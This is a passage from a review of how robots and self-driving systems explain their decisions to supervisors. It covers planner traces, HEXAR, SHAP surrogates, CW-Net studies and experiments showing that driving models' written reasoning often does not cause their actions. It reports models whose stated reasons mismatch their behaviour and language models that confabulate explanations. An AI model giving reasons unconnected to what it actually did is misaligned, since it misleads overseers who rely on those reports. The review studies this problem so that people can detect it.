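A stored trace is about as faithful as a robot's explanation can be, since it consists of the events that selected the plan. Engineers can confirm it by removing the belief and running the planner again. But the explanation is true only of the planner, which may be wrong about the world. If dust on the lens caused the false detection, "there is an obstacle ahead" is a faithful account of a mistaken belief. That is still useful, because it directs the supervisor to the camera. The trace also doesn't cover perception, so if a neural network classified the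 dust as an obstacle, the trace contains the classification but not how the network reached it. Luckcuck and colleagues acknowledge that any part of the robot that works entirely outside the Central Executive will also be hard to explain.

### Explaining only the difference

A complete trace can contain far more than the supervisor asked for. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* describes a way to shorten it by including only what distinguishes the action taken from the one the supervisor expected.

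The method represents the planner's options as a tree, with goals at the top and actions at the tips. Below the goals are either steps the robot must complete or alternatives it must choose from. The software builds an explanation from the goals the robot was pursuing, the beliefs that made an option available or ruled it out, and the robot's preferences between available options.

In the paper's example, an office robot wants coffee. It can use the kitchen, which requires a staff card, take a coffee pod from Ann's office or buy a cup from a shop. Ann is out, and the robot has money, a card of its own and access to a colleague's card. It picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen. The full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six factors:

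- it wanted kitchen coffee
- it had its own card
- a colleague's card was available
- Ann was not in her office
- it preferred its own card to a colleague's
- it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee

If the person asks "why did you get your own card instead of your colleague's?", the software finds the point in the tree where the paths to the two actions separate. It drops the goals and conditions above that point because they apply to both actions. The two remaining factors are that the robot had its own card and that it preferred to use it. If the person names no alternative, the software works out an answer for every possible alternative and combines the answers, so a vague question gets a longer reply.

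The rover's answer to the question about C and B would leave out the general goal of patrolling the store, which both destinations serve, but would keep the belief about the obstacle.

To keep explanations short, the method assumes that the action in the question is the first one that surprised the person asking, and leaves out the conditions that allowed earlier actions. A supervisor who looked up late and asked about the wrong step could therefore get a true answer that omits the original mistake. Because the robot chose its own card when both were available, the basic method infers that it preferred that card. But if the program simply takes the first workable option in a list, "preferred" makes an arbitrary order sound like a judgement. The paper's user study had mixed results, which suggests that shorter answers don't necessarily help people more.

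### Sending the question to the right module

Both methods explain a planner, but many odd movements start in other parts of the robot. Users rarely know how the software is divided, so they ask "why didn't you bring it?" rather than "why did localisation fail?" *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends each question to an explainer made for the relevant module.

One wheeled home-assistance robot has five modules, each deliberately given a different kind of explainer. The speech module's explainer covers one failure, running out of time before the end of an utterance, and gives a fixed sentence for it. A language model explains navigation from the logs, after a filter has removed repetitive entries. The module that asks people for help uses a causal model, which searches for a change that would have led to a different outcome. A language model also explains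 the task planner, and a statistical method shows which ingredients led the robot to recommend a particular pizza.

A selector chooses which explainer answers. It first checks whether any module failed during the last task or the plan was invalid, and if so it chooses the explainer for that fault. Otherwise, a language model chooses an explainer based on the wording of the question.

Love and colleagues tested HEXAR on 20 situations with known causes. They had arranged most of these themselves, for example by putting obstacles in the robot's path or leaving it plugged into its charger. They ran each situation with three different instructions and asked three questions about every run, for a total of 180 answers. They compared HEXAR with two simpler systems that had the same information. One was a single language model that read all the logs, and the other ran all five explainers and had a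 language model merge their answers.

| Result | HEXAR | One language model reading all logs | All five explainers, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the true cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Included something false | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Gave the true cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time to answer | 1.73 s | 7.86 s | 10.05 s |

The merged answers show how extra information can do harm. When the robot stayed still because it was charging, HEXAR gave that as the reason. The merged version also mentioned the charger, but falsely added that the robot's plan had wrongly skipped the kitchen. A supervisor who believed that would have looked for a second fault. HEXAR's selector chose the wrong explainer only once in 180 cases, and the robot then replied that it did not have enough information.

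Few evaluations plant a known cause and check whether the explanation contains it, although this is a sound way to measure accuracy. But the result comes from one robot in one flat. Three of the paper's authors scored the answers, although they didn't know which system had produced each one and disagreed on only about 1% of them. The language model was small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes with raw logs.

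More importantly for oversight, each test situation had a cause that one of the explainers was built to cover. The rover with a dusty lens would be harder. Its perception software reports an obstacle, its planner correctly avoids it, and its controller drives smoothly to C. No module reports a failure, so the selector would have to choose an explainer from the wording of the question alone.

### Explaining a neural network from outside

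A neural network that converts camera images or other measurements directly into steering or braking has no list of beliefs. Engineers usually explain it post hoc, using a separate process that analyses the network's behaviour. The resulting explanation is not guaranteed to match how the network produced its output.

Some post hoc methods highlight the inputs that influenced a decision. LIME, the method behind HEXAR's pizza explanations, makes small changes to the inputs around one decision and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the difference between one output and the average output among the inputs. Suppose a car's braking command averages 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and is now 0.60. SHAP might attribute 0.35 of the difference to the short distance to the car in front, 0.15 to the speed at which the gap is closing and 0.05 to everything else. Other methods approximate the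 original model with a simpler one, called a surrogate, that is easier to analyse.

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI analysis of brake control in CARLA*, applied SHAP to surrogates of a braking controller in a driving simulator. The controller had learned to imitate a set of handwritten rules, using 14 measurements such as speed and the distance to the vehicle in front. They recorded its braking in two simulated towns and trained a surrogate for each town to reproduce the recordings. Each surrogate accounted for about 96% of the variation in braking on data not used to train it. According to SHAP, the main influences were the distance to the vehicle ahead, the closing speed and the time to collision, all of which are sensible reasons to brake.

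But the controller combined the network with a safety fallback. Under conditions that Wang and colleagues had defined as risky, the fallback calculated its own braking command from the handwritten rules, and the car applied whichever command was stronger. The fallback was active 79% of the time in one town and less than 0.1% of the time in the other. In the first town, therefore, much of the reassuring explanation reflected the fallback's behaviour and gave a misleading impression of what the network had learned. Wang and colleagues discovered this because they knew the fallback existed and analysed it separately. An investigator with only the driving records could have attributed the fallback's sensible braking to the network.

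So a surrogate can imitate behaviour very accurately and still be wrong about what causes it. The three main influences also overlap, because the simulator calculates time to collision from the distance and the closing speed. A surrogate could make nearly the same predictions from different combinations of them, and SHAP's attributions would not show which combination the controller used. To find out, engineers would have to change the controller's own input measurements one at a time. Another approach is to design the controller to avoid the problem, as with CW-Net, a driving planner that makes its decisions through named concepts.

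### Language models that narrate, and robots that write before they act

Language models have made explanations easy to produce, since they can turn any record into a fluent reply. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a model without the relevant logs may confabulate, giving answers that are statistically likely but unrelated to what the robot did. Access to logs does not fully prevent false answers. The single language model in the HEXAR comparison had all the information that HEXAR used, and 28% of its answers still included something false. It is safer to have another method find the cause and use the language model only to phrase it, as HEXAR does with the output of its causal model.

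Narration is always post hoc, because the narrator had no part in the decision. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes in camera images and instructions in words, and produces movements. Some recent VLAs first write a short piece of reasoning, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and then generate the movement with that text among their inputs. Unlike narration, this text could be one of the causes of the movement, but it isn't necessarily one, because the network can also work out a path from the images alone.

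Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish functional reasoning from faithful reasoning. Reasoning is functional if writing it improves the robot's performance, and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Their strict definition of faithfulness uses the same test as the rover's obstacle example. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right" in the reasoning, the car's path must turn right, and the images must not be able to restore the original path by bypassing the reasoning.

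This test is impractical to run constantly during training, so Foutter and colleagues also define a weaker test based on consistency. It checks five links, including whether the description matches the scene, whether the decision follows from the justification and whether the path carries out the decision. Each link scores 1 or 0, and the overall score is their product, so one broken link reduces it to 0. They show that a faithful model must pass all five checks, but that an unfaithful model can also pass if it writes consistent text and calculates the path without using that text.

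Inconsistency is therefore evidence against an explanation, while consistency is only weak evidence for it. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the mismatch between a robot's written plan and the outcome of its movements the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap". A supervisor may notice such a mismatch by comparing the text with what the robot does, but when the two match, only an experiment can show whether the text caused the movement.

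### Does the written reasoning drive the car?

Early evidence came from *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), for which Song, Huai and colleagues built a set of about 50,000 driving examples and trained models with different parts of the examples left out. Removing the written reasoning made little difference to the quality of the planned paths, but removing the text inputs that described the car's own motion, its recent history and its route caused large drops. One model trained with no images and no reasoning planned at least as well as a complete one. Song and colleagues proposed that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not drive the planning.

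In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues tested whether a driving model acts on the reasoning it has just written, which comparing separately trained models cannot show. They edited the reasoning of four already trained models and measured how far the planned path moved. They changed the meaning of the text in several ways, such as swapping left and right in "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side". They also deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler.

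A network may react slightly to any change of wording, so for each scene they subtracted how far a paraphrase with the same meaning moved the path. If *d*(edit) is the average distance between the original path and the path after an edit, the effect of the edit is *d*(edit) − *d*(paraphrase). For scale, they compared each effect with the change caused by blanking out the model's cameras. In a separate check without edits, they counted how often a model that wrote "left" or "right" planned a path that ended on that side.

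| Model | Effect of deleting the text or using filler, as a share of the camera effect | Effect of changing the meaning, as a share of the camera effect | Path ended on the side named in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 17% to 26% | 1% to 10% | 187 of 202 scenes in one dataset, 66 of 74 in another |
| ORION | 7% to 8% | −1% to 4% | Too few scenes |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 1% to 7% | 2% to 15% | 59 of 121 |
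| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0% to 3% | 14% to 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's words and path nearly always agree, as the last column shows, but changing the meaning of the words moved the path much less than deleting them did. The agreement may come from a shared source, such as the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives with its images. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of edited text more than any other model. Yet the side named in its own text matched its path less than half the time, so a supervisor who read "nudge left" would have learned almost nothing about which way the car was about to go.

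Manalu and colleagues also used image-editing software to remove the object given as the reason in a model's output, such as a stopped vehicle, and ran the model again. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, which shows that the text depends on the camera images, but the new path didn't always match the new text.

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, found a similar split between agreement and causation in three of the same models. ORION's reasoning agreed with its driving more consistently than that of the Alpamayo models. The researchers then took text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. The text shortened the distance that ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds at 82% of the steps, and by an average of 0.44 metres over all steps. This effect did not depend on the text's meaning. The same words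 in random order had practically the same effect, 0.43 metres, and a string that repeated the single word "depicts" had nearly twice as much.

Alpamayo-1.5 passed this test. Inserting reasoning about a pedestrian or a stopped car made it plan to slow down on an empty road, and inserting reasoning about accelerating made it plan to go slightly faster. After 5.9 seconds with the imaginary car in its reasoning, it had travelled 20.1 metres less than normal. Reinserting the model's own text did not change its plans, so the editing itself did not cause these changes. Nguyen and colleagues regard the size of these effects as an upper limit, because the model had learned from real roads and the simulator's artificial images probably weakened its vision and gave the text more influence.

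If the text influences the driving, better text should produce better driving. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, using a second model that reads Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning as it is written. When a mistake seems likely, the second model shifts the choice of the next words towards a more accurate continuation. This raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by another AI model. On the 300 simulated drives where the car had originally strayed furthest from the recorded route, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 drives it fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance.

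These results suggest that Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning text influences what it does, but only to a limited extent. The evidence for this influence is clearest for slowing down and speeding up, while the worst failures involve left and right. The text may affect speed more than steering, though none of these experiments compared the two directly.

Even when a model's reasoning influences how a car drives, it can give the wrong reasons. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about what does and does not affect a car in real street scenes. At a green light, for example, the light causes the car to proceed, a pedestrian waiting at the kerb could become relevant within half a second, and a van parked out of the way is irrelevant. Most of the questions were yes-or-no, yet the best model answered only 70.6% correctly, and four models did worse than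 random guessing. Models that answered better did not plan more accurate paths, so good driving is not evidence that a model can identify the causes of its own behaviour.

### Does it drive the robot arm?

Karnik and colleagues also applied their method to DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model often wrote that it was holding an object when its gripper was empty. With the correction, the share of accurate statements about what the gripper held rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the arm's task performance did not improve. It completed 78.9% of its tasks before the correction and 78.3% afterwards, over 1,509 attempts.

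To see why, they compared what the model wrote with what its gripper did next. When the text expressed an intention to grasp or release something, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. Some of the intended movements may have come later, since each piece of reasoning covers only ten short steps. The opposite movements are harder to explain. In a further test on 100 attempts, the arm succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning at all. These differences could be due to chance, but the test provides no evidence that the arm needed its reasoning.

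The same model can depend on its reasoning under other conditions. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) found in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that when only the text identified the goal, correct reasoning restored 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to a faulty instruction. In most robot tasks, the scene shows much of what to do, so the model can succeed without its written reasoning. The result of a faithfulness test therefore applies only to the kind of task tested.

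### Can training make the reasoning faithful?

Ordinary training doesn't reliably make a robot's stated reasoning match its actions. Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of an Alpamayo model on 200 driving scenes, one of which had additional training that rewarded better driving. The additional training often improved the planned path even where the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

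The researchers then trained their own model with a critic, named Pinocchio, that rewards reasoning that matches the scene and in which each step follows logically from the last. This model scored 4% higher on faithfulness than a model trained with the best existing method for aligning words with actions, and 18% higher than one trained only for accurate paths. It was also 1.6 times as responsive as a leading model when the researchers edited unusual hazards into or out of a scene. The response to edited scenes is better evidence of faithfulness than the faithfulness score, which measures consistency, because a model can be consistent without being faithful.

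Faithfulness can also change between versions of a model. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, inserted reasoning had three to five times less effect on Alpamayo-R1 than on its successor, Alpamayo-1.5, which had more training. A developer who shows a supervisor a robot's written reasoning would need to repeat the tests on the tasks the robot will perform after every update.

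## Do explanations help people predict what a robot will do?

Researchers can test a supervisor's mental model of a robot by asking the supervisor to predict what it will do, or would do if something in the scene changed, and comparing those predictions with its actual behaviour. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose asking people to predict an agent's next action or identify its goal. In both tests, the explanation must not reveal the answer. If a rover's screen shows "turning towards Waypoint C", anyone can predict the turn without knowing the reason for it.

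*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2026) reports one of the most realistic tests of whether explanations help people predict what a robot will do. Researchers from MIT and the self-driving car company Motional installed an explainable planner called CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network) on a real car and recorded how its explanations changed what people expected the car to do.

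### How CW-Net chooses a path

CW-Net modifies an existing planner. The original planner takes a list of objects detected by the perception system and generates 146 candidate trajectories, or paths the car could follow. A neural network encodes each candidate, together with the scene, as a list of numbers, and a final "reward layer" turns that list into a single score. Paths that more closely resemble human driving score higher, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. The planner learned this scoring from 80 hours of expert driving. The numbers in the encoding have no names, so nobody can tell from them why one path scored higher than another.

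CW-Net adds a step with names. A classifier turns each encoding into values for eight or ten concepts, depending on the version, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". A new reward layer then scores the path from those values alone. In symbols, the car follows the candidate *τ* that has the highest value of

*R*′(*C*(*E*(*h*, *τ*)))

Here *h* is a numerical summary of the scene, *E* combines *h* with the path *τ*, *C* converts the result into concepts, and *R*′ scores the concepts. In the original planner, the score is *R*(*E*(*h*, *τ*)).

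Kenny and colleagues trained only the classifier and the new reward layer, and left the rest of the network as it was. Training reduces a number called the loss, which in this case averages two parts:

total loss = ½ (concept loss + trajectory loss)

The concept loss is high when the classifier mislabels a recorded scene, for example by missing that the car was within 3 metres of another vehicle. The trajectory loss is high when the new reward layer ranks a different path above the one the original planner chose. CW-Net therefore learns to copy the original planner, including its faults. In simulation, its driving scores differed from the original planner's by less than 1%.

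Kenny and colleagues call the explanations "causally faithful" because the concept values are the only input to the final score. Few experiments with people and robots consider faithfulness. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies of how people and robots interpret each other's thinking, and none had checked whether the explanations matched the robot's reasoning.

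### Three surprises on a test track

The team first tested the car on a private track. A safety driver sat at the wheel, with a support engineer and a researcher on board. A dashboard showed the planned path and its concept values as percentages. The researchers set a rough plan for each day but did not stage the surprises. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), a Motional engineer's account of the project, acknowledges that the company used an earlier experimental planner with "notable gaps", which gave the car plenty of odd behaviour to explain.

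In one place, the car kept stopping just short of a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high value for CLOSE, the concept for being within 3 metres of another vehicle, and vehicles were parked nearby. The driver steered the car away from them by hand and switched self-driving back on. The CLOSE value fell, and the car drove on.

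That explanation led to a correct prediction, but it came from a different version of CW-Net, in which the classifier ran in parallel with the original reward layer and did not influence the path. Its output was therefore a post hoc explanation. The event suggests that an explanation can be useful without being faithful by design, but it is not evidence for the causal design that is CW-Net's main selling point.

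Elsewhere, the car reliably braked beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the value for the concept "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, and its speed and concept values changed in almost the same way as before. This disproved the driver's theory but did not fully prove the alternative, that the planner was treating the scene like training examples with a stopped vehicle in them. CW-Net's design allows a more direct test, which is to hold the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" at zero and see whether the car drives on.

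The third surprise involved a cyclist. The car stopped safely every time, so the driver had no obvious reason to worry, yet the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this over repeated tests and began to engage self-driving at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate backup system had braked to prevent the collision.

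This case is the most valuable of the three for oversight because the car's behaviour alone would have given the driver false confidence. It is also the only one in which Kenny and colleagues recorded a supervisor becoming more cautious. But they had no comparison group of drivers without the display, and someone who repeatedly approaches a cyclist in an experimental car may slow down for other reasons.

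### What the labels mean

A driver also needs the labels on the display to be accurate. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* says that a large training set enabled CW-Net to identify concepts accurately, but CW-Net's measured precision was low. Averaged over the concepts, it was right only 23% of the time when it reported a concept as present. It detected 77% of the cases in which a concept was present. Results also varied greatly between concepts. On a combined measure that runs from 0 to 1, CW-Net scored 0.82 for recognising that the car was moving slowly and close to zero for recognising a nearby cyclist.

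Kenny and colleagues reply that badly recognised concepts are often particularly useful, because they can show what the planner doesn't represent. For example, if the planner's encoding doesn't distinguish red traffic lights from green ones, that may be why the car stops or goes at the wrong time. The researchers also expect better-trained planners to separate concepts more clearly.

The cyclist supports this argument, and so does the imaginary stopped vehicle, since a driver would want to know that a false detection had made the car brake. But the argument holds only if a poor reading reflects a fault in the planner, and the classifier may instead have learned a concept badly. The team needed an analysis after the event to establish why the cyclist reading was low, which a driver approaching a cyclist can't do. Slowing down is a sensible response to a suspiciously low reading, but a false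 high reading could reassure a driver that the car had braked for a good reason.

It is also hard to call the explanations faithful because half of the training loss rewards concept values that help CW-Net copy the original planner, whether or not they fit their names. A value labelled "close to cyclist" could therefore influence the car's path by carrying other information, which would make its label misleading. The dashboard also shows the concepts only for the chosen path, so the driver can't see how they differed from those of the 145 rejected paths.

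### Larger groups watching replays

Three incidents with professional drivers are too few to show how often such explanations help, so Kenny and colleagues also showed video replays of the three track events to nine drivers and engineers from Motional and 30 members of the public. Participants rated two possible reasons for the car's behaviour, predicted what it would do if something changed, and stated how confident they were. They then watched the same videos with CW-Net's explanations and answered again.

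Mental models improved for eight of the nine experts and 27 of the 30 non-experts. A mental model counted as improved if the participant switched to the right reason, became more confident in it, or became less confident in the wrong one, so participants could improve while still being wrong. People whose mental models improved also tended to make better predictions.

The study's design made a favourable result fairly likely. Every participant saw the explanations on the second viewing, and no group watched the videos twice without explanations. A display that reads "close to another vehicle" also strongly hints at which of two reasons the researchers consider correct. All the videos showed incidents in which a driver's first guess had been wrong and CW-Net had pointed towards a better one. The study confirms that the public can understand the explanations in those incidents, but it does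 not show that the explanations would be right in most others.

A larger study by Kenny and colleagues did include a comparison group. It used SAGAT, the pause-and-question test of situation awareness, and analysed answers from 99 of the 100 people recruited online. Of these, 51 saw street scenes from Las Vegas with CW-Net's concepts, and the other 48 saw the same scenes with the car's speed and steering. Six clips showed surprising behaviour, such as an unnecessary stop, and six showed ordinary driving. After each clip, participants answered four questions about perception, one about comprehension and one about projection.

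Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. A positive value here means that the group with explanations did better. If scores follow a bell curve, *d* can be converted into the share of the comparison group that an average participant with explanations would outscore.

| Question | *d* in surprising clips | Share of comparison group outscored in surprising clips | *d* in ordinary clips |
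|---|---|---|---|
| Perception: what is the car taking into account? | 1.29 | About 90% | 0.09 |
| Comprehension: why is it doing that? | 1.00 | About 84% | −0.51 |
| Projection: what would it do if something changed? | 0.61 | About 73% | −0.14 |

All three differences in the surprising clips were statistically significant. The effect was largest for perception, where the display almost gave participants the answer. It was smallest for projection, at 0.61, because participants had to work out the consequences themselves. That effect is still respectable, and projection is the fairest measure of whether people can predict what the car will do.

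None of the differences in ordinary clips was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Kenny and colleagues conclude that explanations did no harm there. That conclusion is too strong, because participants with explanations scored half a standard deviation lower on comprehension, a difference that would have been significant with groups of this size if it had been the only comparison. The difference may be due to chance, but it needs another test because most driving is ordinary, and a display that often shows things that aren't there could give people false reasons for normal behaviour.

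A bigger problem is that a person, not CW-Net, was driving the car. Motional considered the planner too experimental for public roads, so CW-Net only ran in the background. Kenny and colleagues then picked out moments when the human's driving resembled the planner's mistakes on the track, such as getting stuck beside other vehicles. Participants who explained why the car had stopped were therefore explaining a stop that a person had made. Their answers show that people can draw the intended conclusions from the concepts, but because the planner never controlled the car on those streets, the answers can't show that people would have correctly predicted its behavior there.

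The online participants also could not control the car. MIT News suggests that a driver who knew about the cyclist problem "could reduce speed or engage manual driving mode sooner". This is plausible, but no study of CW-Net measured whether drivers took over sooner or more safely.

### Explanations that make predictions worse

In other experiments, the wrong kind of explanation left people no better at prediction, or apparently worse. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked 29 people to predict the next move of simulated search-and-rescue agents, first without an explanation and then with one. One agent cleared rubble and another healed the victims underneath. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first, and participants did not know which strategy they were watching.

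Zhang and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation. For their own method, they trained a decision tree to imitate the agent, extracted the rules that applied in the current situation and had a language model turn them into prose. For the second, they gave the language model samples of the agent's behaviour instead of the rules. The third presented the rules in a fixed template, and the fourth came from a human expert.

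The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the decision-tree method as with no explanation, and not significantly different from the odds with the human expert. They were 14 times as high as with the explanations based on samples of behaviour, and 18 times as high as with the bare rules. These ratios imply that both weaker kinds of explanation were worse than none, although Zhang and colleagues did not report that comparison. For someone with a 50% chance of predicting correctly without an explanation, the ratios would mean a chance of about 80% with the decision-tree method and about 20% with either of the weaker kinds.

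A separate check of the explanations suggests how samples of behaviour misled people. The language model's explanations tended to rest on the assumption that an agent would clear rubble immediately, as a sensible rescuer might. Zhang and colleagues took 20 situations in which an exploring agent made a move that fitted either strategy. Explanations based on samples of behaviour identified the true strategy in none of them, while those based on the decision tree identified it in 18. A supervisor who also assumes that agents clear rubble immediately will find the mistaken explanations convincing.

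Participants could not reliably tell when an explanation contained invented facts. They also showed no significant preference for the decision-tree explanations over the sample-based ones, even though their predictions differed greatly between the two. Some said in interviews they knew an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could be true of a different strategy. The participants were university students looking at a simple grid, and trained rescue workers might be harder to satisfy. Even so, asking users which explanation they prefer would have been a poor way to choose one.

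Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, found a similar gap between how well people thought they understood and how well they actually did. They trained neural networks to play the video game *Ms. Pacman* with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, staying alive, or losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people saw explanations of the networks' play and chose which goal each network was pursuing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

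| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating of own understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants felt they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but their accuracy with the sentence was close to chance. The highlighted image misled them, since the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that such images work only if people and the network associate the same features with the same goal. For instance, people who saw the network attending to a ghost might assume the goal was to catch the ghost when it was to be caught.

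Some participants found the survey confusing, and a game is much simpler than real driving. But the ranking makes sense, because the video and the forecast concern what the network will do over time, while the other two explain only its next action. A supervisor who wants to know where a robot is heading may learn little from a detailed explanation of a single action.

These results cast doubt on studies that ask people only whether they feel able to predict a robot. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues showed 112 people real test results for robot arms doing kitchen tasks. The more information participants received about success rates and typical failures, the more they agreed that they had enough to predict the outcome. This is useful evidence about what people want to know, but more information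 could make people feel better able to predict a robot without improving their predictions.

People may also ignore a prediction aid or fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, a robot arm used eyes or arrows to show where it was about to move. Of the 28 participants who had these cues, 20 said they never or only sometimes used them to predict the target. The cues were misleading during two movements, and only nine participants noticed.

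### Learning the robot's habits in advance

Methods other than live displays can also improve a person's mental model of a robot. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, participants learned how two simulated robots behaved before predicting their routes in new settings. One robot delivered packages across a small grid, gaining points at recharging stations and losing points in mud. These features appeared as coloured shapes so that participants had to learn the robot's priorities from its behaviour rather than common sense.

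Some participants saw the robot take a wrong route and had to correct it. Correcting wrong routes and explaining their own reasoning, aloud or in writing, helped people remember the robot's behaviour for longer. The people who predicted best worked backwards from the robot's choices to what it was trying to gain or avoid. A rover's supervisor could practise this way before a shift by correcting simulated routes past blocked waypoints and areas of high radiation. The supervisor would then have less need to read an explanation while the rover was moving.

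## Do explanations keep a supervisor aware without overloading them?

A supervisor who has learned a robot's habits still needs to know what it is doing now, and gets most of that information from a display. The display's designer has to choose how much of the robot's reasoning to show. Each addition could fill a gap in the supervisor's awareness, but also takes time to read.

### Three levels of information

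*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the SAT model, which many later experiments use. The model sorts what a display shows into three levels, based on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 adds the predicted results, the chance of success and the uncertainty of the forecast.

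Suppose an autonomous cargo ship is heading north at 12 knots when a ferry approaches from its right at 15 knots. International collision rules require the cargo ship to keep out of the ferry's way. The cargo ship's supervisor is on shore, watching an electronic chart like the one in *Decision Transparency for enhanced human-machine collaboration for autonomous ships*, which shows a suggested route, waypoints and symbols for nearby ships. The chart might show the following at each level.

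| SAT level | On the chart | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1: state, goals and actions | The new route, with its waypoints | "Turning 30° right. Destination unchanged." |
| 2: reasoning | A red outline around the ferry | "Collision in 11 minutes on present courses. Ferry is on the right, so this ship must give way." |
| 3: expected results and uncertainty | The predicted positions of both ships at their closest | "Passing behind the ferry in 9 minutes, at 0.75 nautical miles. If the ferry slows to 10 knots, 0.35 nautical miles." |

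In Endsley's theory, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but Chen and colleagues don't think a display always needs to show all three. A supervisor in a hurry might manage with the robot's planned turn and its expected result, without seeing the reasoning behind the turn.

Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise as designers added information, because operators would have more to process. They suggested two ways to limit the increase. The software can calculate things the supervisor would otherwise work out mentally, such as the passing distance. Designers can also build information into symbols already on the screen. For example, the size and opacity of a drone's icon could show how soon it can reach a target and what it can do there.

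### An early test finds no clear benefit

In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (2015), Boyce, Chen and colleagues tested the model on three groups of 15 students, who monitored a simulated robot vehicle travelling with a squad of soldiers. The first group saw icons for the state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanical parts and communications. The second also saw coloured map zones marking dangers and advantages, such as likely shelling or easy terrain. The third saw all of this plus a forecast of the robot's condition at the end of the route, with fainter zones where the information was uncertain.

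The researchers repeatedly stopped the simulation to ask questions. Their main comparison used four questions that every group could answer from its display, such as which of the robot's resources were in good condition. Average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%, from the group with the least information to the group with the most, and no two groups differed significantly on any single question.

The comparison left out questions that the simplest display couldn't answer. When asked why the robot's resources had fallen, students with the simplest display were right 31% of the time, compared with 86% and 79% for the other two groups. Boyce and colleagues considered it unfair to count this question against people who had never seen the answer. That is reasonable, since people naturally do better when their display contains the answer, as the perception questions in the CW-Net study also showed.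 But the excluded question was the most relevant to oversight, because a supervisor can't decide what to do about a failing robot without knowing the cause. The choice of questions therefore largely determines whether such an experiment finds a benefit.

The students also seemed not to use everything in the fullest display. When asked which parts were useful, 11 of the 15 students with the middle display named the map zones, but only three of the 15 with the fullest display did. Twelve of that group named the basic status icons, and none named the forecast. Workload ratings were similar in all three groups, but the students had little to do except watch and answer questions, so they had attention to spare.

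Experiments with more active tasks soon gave better results. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) studied operators who managed several unmanned vehicles with software that was wrong in three of every eight missions. Operators performed better at each higher level of transparency, without a heavier workload or slower responses.

More information did not always help. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five early studies, including Mercado's. Showing the machine's reasoning generally improved performance, but in some studies adding further details made it worse. Only one of the five measured situation awareness, which improved when the display showed reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed how uncertain those outcomes were.

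### What seventeen experiments found

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues describes an overall trend towards a benefit from transparency across 17 experiments, though results varied a lot. Of the nine experiments that measured situation awareness, about half found an improvement on at least one measure, and the rest found no difference. None found that transparency reduced awareness.

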